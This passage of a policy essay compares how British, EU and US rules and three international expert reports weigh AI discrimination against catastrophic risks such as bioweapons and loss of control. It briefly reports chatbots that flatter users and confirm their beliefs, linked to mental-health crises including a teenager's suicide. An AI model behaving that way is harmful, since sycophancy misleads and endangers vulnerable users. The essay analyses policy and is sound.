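Stephenson also described a case in which the state was the deployer. Britain's tax authority used travel data to find people who had gone abroad and were still claiming child benefit. In 63% of cases, she said, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had flown out and returned overland through Ireland, and others had never boarded their flights.

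The most substantial work on bias since the renaming has come from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). For *Recruitment rewired*, ICO staff spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. They concluded that many employers were probably letting software make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and without all the safeguards the law requires. Applicants have a right to contest a fully automated decision, but an employer that thinks a person is making the decision won't tell them it is automated. The ICO also urged employers to do more to monitor their tools for bias.

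The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit their software. Companies with something to hide had no reason to volunteer, so the findings may understate the problem. They also do not show how often the tools discriminated. In the same period, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the Act allows automated decisions in more circumstances, including with no human involvement, except where they rely on specially protected kinds of data.

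In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected the claim that existing law was enough. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal position "patchy and confused". The committee objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations are often smaller and less able to find a fault. It asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. The ICO had told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

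Both can be right, because a law may forbid an outcome that is hard to detect. Rejected applicants seldom have the data on other candidates needed to prove discrimination. None of the three regulators can block a product before it goes on sale, and the equality commission has little money to look for faults afterwards. The ministers' claim is therefore largely correct about who is liable, but much weaker on whether anyone will be caught.

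In November, a second parliamentary committee, on business, called for a different law, an AI Safety and Security Bill. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps the bill should close, including the lack of powers to inspect models, require incident reports and halt unsafe training. Closing several of these gaps would also help someone investigating bias. Both committees want a new regulator and point out that the AI Security Institute can test models only with the companies' cooperation.

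The government had made no commitments to the human rights committee by its deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. It has also not passed the frontier AI bill it promised. Giving priority to catastrophic risk has brought staff and political attention in Britain, but no statute. This counts against the claim that catastrophic risk used up legislative time that would otherwise have gone to discrimination.

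### The two tracks of the EU's AI Act

The European Union legislated, and it began with present harms. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 would have regulated AI mainly by what people use it for. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models, largely in response to ChatGPT. Since February 2025, the act has also banned some practices outright, such as most software that infers workers' emotions.

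One track covers high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, education and policing. A supplier of hiring software must examine its training data for bias, keep technical records and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that affect them.

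The other track is for general-purpose models. All their developers must provide documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and the definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights.

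A code of practice tells developers how to comply with this second track. Independent experts wrote it in 2024 and 2025, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. The first draft, from November 2024, listed "large-scale discrimination" among the main systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation. In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts moved it to a secondary list of risks for companies to consider.

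The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks in five broad areas, including fundamental rights. The code's examples include discrimination, privacy and non-consensual intimate images. A company must therefore always assess the risk from bioweapons, but after considering discrimination it can decide for itself whether its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

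Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the talks after the third draft because it saw no real protection for access to reliable information. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the drafters had made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. Campaigners also objected that they had worse access to the drafters than the model developers did.

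The drafters could argue on legal grounds that discrimination is not a systemic risk, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and small and old systems also reject people unfairly. This argument is good for a single employer's hiring tool, but weaker when thousands of companies build products on one biased leading model, because the act's definition also refers to harm that spreads at scale from a model to the products built on it.

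Concern about catastrophe probably had more influence here than on the British renaming. Yoshua Bengio chaired the drafting group on technical measures against systemic risk, and three of the four fixed risks are the ones catastrophic-risk researchers worry about most. But companies also wanted a short list, and discrimination was among the easiest items to remove because the high-risk track already dealt with it. Dividing the work this way was defensible as long as both tracks took effect.

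The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, when the Commission also gained the power to enforce the model duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has delayed the high-risk duties and added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

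| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate and child abuse imagery | None | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

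For 16 months, the Commission can fine a frontier model developer for neglecting the risk of bioweapons, while the supplier of a hiring tool has no duty under the act to check it for bias. Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but violations are hard to detect, as in Britain.

Deregulation explains the delay much better than concern about catastrophe does. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package to ease digital rules for business, and argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, attacked the package as a rollback of protections. The missing standards were a real difficulty, because a company can't easily prove it has managed bias properly if nobody has agreed what that involves. But officials could have used the extra time to publish interim guidance and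 kept the original date for the simplest duties, such as keeping records.

It is harder to explain why European officials did not delay the frontier duties too. If the aim was to help business, a delay would also have helped the largest American developers. One reason is that those developers already had a code to follow. Another is that the frontier duties affect a few companies, most of which had signed the code, while the high-risk duties affect employers, banks and public bodies in every member state. Officials could have acted for either reason without thinking that bioweapons matter more than discrimination.

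By contrast, legislators added the ban on intimate imagery to a law meant to reduce regulation, in the months after Grok's users had posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of women on X. The ban covers a narrow practice that hardly anyone will defend, needs no technical standards and costs ordinary employers nothing. Rules against discrimination do need technical standards, and they can be costly for employers, who may need to change how they hire even when nobody intended to treat anyone unfairly.

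### American instructions to drop diversity and misinformation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that many companies use. In July 2024, as President Biden's executive order required, NIST added a profile for generative AI with twelve risks. The profile lists them alphabetically, which is why information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons comes first and harmful bias sixth. The list also includes privacy, false or misleading information, cybersecurity and abusive sexual content.

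NIST's staff explained that they had left out speculative risks from future systems and included only risks with some evidence behind them, which is the critics' own test. Their list therefore omits loss of control, but it includes CBRN information, which covers bioweapons, alongside bias.

A year later, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the main framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the 2023 framework, diversity, equity and inclusion appear mainly in guidance on who should take part in managing risk. The advice to manage harmful bias is separate, and NIST could keep or remove it, depending on how broadly it reads the instruction.

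The same plan has sections on testing frontier models for biological and cyber dangers, on deepfakes used as evidence in court, and on training workers whose jobs AI changes. Two months earlier, Trump had also signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The administration's policy therefore covered three of the critics' four concerns at least partly, but not discrimination, the one most closely tied to a dispute between the parties.

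Fear of catastrophe cannot have caused this. In Paris in February 2025, Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and in June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The officials who removed diversity from the framework were at least as dismissive of existential risk as Bender or Hanna, though for very different reasons. They were still interested in bias as they understood it. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models free of ideological bias and treats some efforts to correct for race and sex as a form of that bias.

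The administration also weakened the existing law that might have filled the gap. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group without good reason. Most discrimination by software takes this form. People can still sue, as job applicants did in *Mobley v. Workday*, but they have to find the evidence and pay for the case themselves.

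## How international reports tried to cover both agendas

Three groups of experts who wrote international reports between January 2025 and November 2026 differed in which subjects they covered, which they put first and which they left to others. The International AI Safety Report at first covered a broad range of subjects, then left some of them to the United Nations. A UN panel described benefits, present harms and possible catastrophes together. A group convened by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, judged the urgency of each risk separately from how bad its consequences could be.

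### From breadth to a division of labour

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired throughout. For the first full edition (Bengio, 2025), he led 96 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. They covered only general-purpose AI because researchers had studied its risks less. This excluded narrow systems, even harmful ones such as the American hospital tool that underestimated Black patients' needs.

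Within that limit, the experts covered a wide range of risks. Under malicious use, they listed fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks. They placed bias under malfunctions, alongside unreliability and loss of control. Under systemic risks, meaning the society-wide effects of deployment, they discussed labour markets, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

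The report's contents page suggests that it gave present harms more than token coverage. The section on the environment takes up about 11 pages, loss of control 10, labour markets 9, biological and chemical attacks 9, bias 8 and cyberattacks 7. Page counts are a crude measure of priority, but these show no clear preference for misuse and loss of control, the focus of the summit that led to the report.

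The experts covered solutions much more narrowly. Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe, a member of the advisory panel, had already complained about this in a note of dissent printed in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments "a significant omission" and asked later editions to consider regulation as well as technical fixes. The 2025 edition nevertheless had a part called "Technical approaches to risk management".

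A week after the report was published, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology criticized its emphasis on technical fixes in detail in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). He draws on system safety, the engineering discipline of finding hazards in a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. He argues that safety is a property of such a system, never of a model alone, and that it differs from reliability. The hospital tool, for example, could have predicted costs perfectly and still directed care away from people who needed it.

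Dobbe also objects that the experts presented their risks "without broader reflection on how complete these lists are", and without explaining how they had negotiated what to include. This complaint is the more important one for setting priorities, because evidence alone can't determine which subjects belong on a list of risks, even if the list looks like a scientific finding. His alternative, system safety, is less developed on this point. Engineers can use it to examine a hazard, but officials would still have to decide whether to examine hiring software or pathogens first.

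He goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, partly because of the "curse of flexibility". The more uses a product has, the harder it is to work out in advance how each could go wrong. This is a real difficulty for a language model that people use for both schoolwork and hacking. But it doesn't follow that every such model is equally dangerous, or that testing one for a particular hazard is useless.

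The next edition, from February 2026, was closer to Dobbe's position on method but narrower in scope. Bengio and colleagues renamed the part on solutions "Risk management" and gave it sections on institutional challenges and on building society's resilience. Dobbe was an informal reviewer, and one of the core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had worked with him on analysing hazards in AI systems. The writers restricted the report to "emerging risks", which they define as risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the previous edition had also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They also dropped the separate sections on market concentration and the research gap between countries.

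Bengio explains the narrower scope in his foreword, writing that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the new UN panel. The report also refers back to the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories had treated frontier risks separately from fairness, privacy and human rights. Bengio says the change followed "extensive consultation" but doesn't say who took part or what they wanted, so Dobbe's question about how the experts choose their risks still has no full answer.

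"Emerging" risks here include harms that are already happening. The 2026 edition has a section on criminal uses of AI-generated content, covering scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images. It also has one on labour markets and a new one on human autonomy, which discusses AI companions. Bengio and colleagues describe fraud and sexual deepfakes as well documented, but note a shortage of systematic data on how common and severe they are.

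The definition poorly explains which harms the report covers. It kept harms from "nudifying" apps and voice cloning, although neither needs a frontier model. The report dropped bias in the language models that screen job applicants, although audits of those models conflict, so the uncertainty is high. One possible defence is that bias already has a large research literature and other bodies to deal with it, but so do labour markets, which the report kept.

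The page counts give little support for the idea that coverage of bias was cut to make room for bioweapons. The sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control took up about 26 of the 87 pages on individual risks in 2025, and about 22 of 51 in 2026. Their share rose from 30% to 43%, but their combined length fell. The two editions have different layouts, so small differences mean nothing. The cuts may have been meant to shorten the report, or to give experts more time for each remaining subject.

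People who doubt forecasts of catastrophe helped with both editions. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. They had argued in 2024 that nobody can defend a probability for human extinction by AI. The 2025 writing group also included Deborah Raji, who had audited commercial face-classification software with Joy Buolamwini, and Emma Strubell, known for her estimates of the energy used to train language models. Raji and Strubell were not in the 2026 group, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, joined it.

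These contributors make the report hard to dismiss as the work of one camp, but listing them doesn't show that they approved of its priorities. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent any contributor's views, and give Bengio ultimate responsibility for it.

The timing also raises the question of whether the British government influenced the narrower scope. Staff of the British AI institute made up most of the secretariat for both editions, and the rest came from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Peter Kyle signed a foreword to the broad 2025 edition a few weeks before he removed bias from the institute's remit, and planning for the narrower edition began the same month he removed it. This could be a coincidence. Bengio and colleagues state that the independent writers had full discretion over the content, and no published document shows that the government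 asked for the change.

### The UN panel's single account

The UN panel was new when the 2026 edition referred readers to it. The General Assembly had established it in 2025, but its 40 members took up their posts only in February 2026, according to Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio. Ressa said at a United Nations briefing that the members had written their first report in about a month and a half.

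In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, the panel's members promise a "balanced" analysis, which they define as "evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This definition concerns the balance between AI's benefits and its risks, so a panel could meet it even if its pages on risk covered only bioweapons or only discrimination.

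In practice, the members spread their attention widely. A press release from the United Nations (2026) lists seven domains:

- the science of AI and its likely course
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

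None of the seven is devoted to catastrophe, and none to fairness. Both subjects come up in several places.

The panel doesn't rank risks, but its summary lists them in an order that seems to be chronological, with documented harms first. It begins with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, followed by severe mental health incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that flatter their users and confirm what they already believe. Misleading content and cyberattacks come next. The members then turn to possible "catastrophic outcomes" in a paragraph that begins "Looking ahead". A reader can't infer from this order that the panel considers sexual deepfakes more serious than losing control of AI.

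The summary lists fraud, along with misuse of biotechnology, among the things novices might do with more advanced systems, even though the FBI had by then published its count of AI-related fraud for 2025.

The members wrote much more about children. They cite an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, and describe a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. They also plan a separate brief on child safety.

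Discrimination gets far less attention. The members don't name it in the summary, though they note there that many harms fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. In the body of the report, they write that badly designed or tested systems can lead to unjust outcomes, and that biased AI can cause discrimination, which most countries prohibit. They mention women, children and racial minorities as groups at risk. They don't estimate how often discrimination happens in hiring, lending or public benefits, or describe any cases in those areas.

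The reports are much more specific about language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise their models for a small fraction of them. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. This is a serious form of unequal treatment, and American and European critics have said less about it. But better translation into Tigrinya would not stop software from rejecting applicants because of their race.

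Reporters at the briefing pressed both co-chairs on why the panel makes no recommendations. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why it had not proposed an international body to test new models before release. A reporter from the news agency AFP said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also begun by describing the science, and that "it didn't work". Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different kinds of thing and that mixing them distorts the facts, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Governments would discuss what to do in a separate forum, which met in Geneva the following week.

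Bengio's separation is sensible, and it explains why the panel has no ranking. Ranking fraud against a possible pandemic requires deciding how much each loss matters. But the members could not avoid such decisions altogether. They write that they chose "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and calling a risk pressing requires a view of what matters. They could have listed the subjects they considered and explained why they left some out, without recommending any policy.

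Agreement among 40 people also has a drawback. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most disputed claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. Negotiation would tend to remove the boldest statements about both extinction and corporate power. Removing them makes the remaining warnings more credible, but a risk might get little space because the members disagreed about it rather than because it is small.

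The work was done quickly, and this shows in some inconsistent figures. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, with no country given. According to the section on the economy, roughly 60% of American employment is in jobs that did not exist in 1940. One passage describes women as the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography, while another makes the much broader claim that girls and women are the targets of 99% of deepfake videos in general. These slips don't undermine the main findings, but it is worth checking a figure's source before quoting it.

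### Whether anyone took up the dropped subjects

Leaving a subject to another body is reasonable only if that body deals with it. The International AI Safety Report dropped its separate sections on six subjects. The table shows how the UN panel treated those subjects five months later.

| Subject | Length in the 2025 edition | Treatment by the UN panel, July 2026 | Separate UN brief planned |
|---|---|---|---|
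| Bias | 8 pages | Short passages in several sections | None named |
| Environment | 11 pages | Part of one domain, and a listed gap in the evidence | Yes |
| Privacy | 5 pages | Short passages, mainly on surveillance and AI companions | None named |
| Copyright | 5 pages | Passing mentions | None named |
| Research gap between countries | 4 pages | Central to several of the main findings | None named |
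| Market concentration | 5 pages | One of the main findings | None named |

The handover worked best for inequality between countries. The United Nations panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. It also describes how a country that depends on foreign models could lose control over its own standards and safeguards. These passages are at least as prominent as the sections they replace.

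A likely reason is that the panel answers to governments. Bengio said that member states asked him and Ressa many questions about the AI divide when the two addressed them in June. A government has good reason to complain that its country lacks computing power, but much less reason to ask a UN body to investigate how its own employers and benefits offices treat minorities. Campaigners might ask for such an investigation, but they don't have seats in the General Assembly.

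Copyright gets the least coverage. The panel mentions it when discussing what attracts investors in computing, and again in a list of laws that may need to adapt. Several passages discuss bias, but together they are far shorter than the eight pages on it that were cut. The panel also omits discrimination from its list of areas where the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions. It may think the evidence is good enough, but it doesn't present that evidence.

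This is an early judgment, because the panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 and its list of planned briefs is open-ended. One brief may cover AI in legal and judicial systems, a subject that would be hard to discuss without addressing discrimination. Until the 2027 report, neither body offers a full international assessment of bias in general-purpose AI to replace the one from January 2025, which predates most current models.

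The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are well placed to close the gap. Bengio leads both, and at least four other panel members, including the computer scientists Hoda Heidari and Bernhard Schölkopf, had contributed to the report. The two bodies could agree on what each will cover and publish the agreement.

The UN panel's coverage of catastrophic risks also has gaps. The General Assembly restricted it to non-military matters, so it leaves out autonomous weapons and military biological or chemical misuse. On attacks by private groups, the panel concludes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The *International AI Safety Report* has a full section on biological and chemical weapons, so on this subject it supplements the panel's work, rather than the other way round.

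### Separate scales for urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference published its assessment in November 2026. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The writing group came from Chinese universities, a Beijing safety institute and the conference's staff. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign organisations such as SaferAI and the British Standards Institution. Several contributors sell the technology the report assesses. The writers describe their conclusions as scholarly assessments that represent no country or institution, and no treaty body or group of governments has endorsed them.

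The paper starts from the premise that public attention and the resources for governing AI are limited, so governments have to make trade-offs. Critics of catastrophe talk have had the most trouble proving this premise. The paper then sorts risks into five areas and describes the evidence and the severity of each one separately.

| Risk area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, rising rapidly | Substantial harm already |
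| Information integrity | False content spreading, with unreliable detection | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses, with a growing danger of failure and overreliance | Increasing, and potentially significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Changes in employment and education still emerging | Limited harm now, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential | Mainly capability tests and expert opinion | Harm beginning to appear, with severe potential consequences |

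The writers consider the first three the "most pressing" at present. Putting catastrophe last resembles the reordering critics have demanded since 2023, but the first area is broader than its name suggests and includes cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge alongside fraud. A chatbot that helped somebody make a pathogen could therefore count as misuse in the first row and as a catastrophic risk in the last.

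The order of the areas also matters less than how the writers rate each situation's urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Each combination of ratings calls for a different response.

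A wave of voice-cloning scams would be urgent, but each case would be fairly contained, so the priority would be reporting cases quickly and stopping the method from spreading. A slow decline in jobs for young people would be widespread but gradual, which calls for long-term monitoring, and for retraining before the damage becomes severe. For dangers that are both urgent and hard to reverse, the recommendation is that developers test for dangerous abilities before release. Officials could then demand stronger safeguards or a delay, and people would have to be able to take over from the system or shut it down. Routine management is enough for problems that are neither urgent nor widespread.

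Unlike a calculation of expected loss, this arrangement doesn't need a precise probability. An official doesn't have to know how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is to see that a test after release would come too late to prevent one. The writers apply the same reasoning to superintelligence and advise caution in research, development and use until developers have established adequate safety. Neither of the other two groups makes such recommendations.

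However, the scales have no thresholds, so two officials could rate the same risk differently. The text is also inconsistent about when tests before release are necessary. In the summary, they are necessary if the harm could be widespread and difficult to reverse, but in the chapter on priorities the situation must also be urgent. This difference matters for biological weapons, where no attack has yet occurred, because an official who judged urgency mainly by current harm could conclude that monitoring was enough. The summary's version is safer, because an irreversible disaster is worth testing for even if it seems distant.

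Discrimination has no area of its own. The fourth area covers employment, education, unequal opportunities and the long-term effects of automated decisions, and the writers describe current harm there as limited. That assessment is hard to accept for hiring software that may have unfairly rejected very large numbers of people. It partly reflects what the writers could count, since the incident counts they cite come from news reports and so favour harms that are easy to see.

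### What each method gains and loses

The broad 2025 edition let officials look up both bias and bioweapons in one place, with evidence for each presented at similar length. It gave no guidance on choosing between them, and a minister who wanted to ignore discrimination could quote another section. Its breadth also made it long, at nearly 300 pages.

A division of labour lets experts concentrate on what they know and makes clear to readers what a report won't cover. The weakness in this case was the handover, because the 2026 edition named a body that had not yet produced anything and had no way of making that body cover particular subjects. The British government made a similar mistake when it handed the subject of bias to a small grant programme. A better handover would name the subjects, get the other body's agreement, set a date, and keep the old section until the replacement was ready.

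By covering both agendas in a single account, the UN panel can show when a present harm and a feared one have the same cause. Flattering chatbots are the best example. The panel describes them as both a danger to vulnerable users today and an alignment failure, meaning that the system's behaviour departs from what people want. It also classes bias as an alignment failure, alongside deception and loss of control. A company that learned to train models without rewarding them for pleasing the user might help both a suicidal teenager and an engineer who needs an honest answer about a safety test. Two specialised reports could easily omit this connection. But a panel that covers everything in a few dozen pages can give each subject only a few sentences, and this brevity hurt the coverage of discrimination most.

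Separate scales are the most useful of these methods for deciding what to do, because they let an official treat fraud as urgent and a pandemic as worth preventing without claiming that one matters more. But they don't determine how to divide a budget: a ministry with $100 million could accept every judgement in the World Internet Conference report and still not know whether to spend $10 million or $90 million on tests before release.

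The reports also overlap too much for their agreement to count as three independent confirmations. The UN panel and the World Internet Conference both cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* repeatedly, and both use the same mathematics experiment, in which nearly 1,000 secondary school students practised more successfully with a chatbot and then did worse without it. Zeng was China's representative on the advisory panel for the safety report's 2025 edition, and Ó hÉigeartaigh informally reviewed the next one. Experts in a small field naturally share colleagues and studies, but a government that wanted a second opinion would have to ask people outside this group, including researchers who study discrimination.

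Setting priorities by current harm also requires records of that harm. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries' preparations for frontier AI risks and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the other countries, officials who wanted to rank harms by urgency would have to rely largely on news coverage, companies' own disclosures and complaints from people who knew AI was involved.
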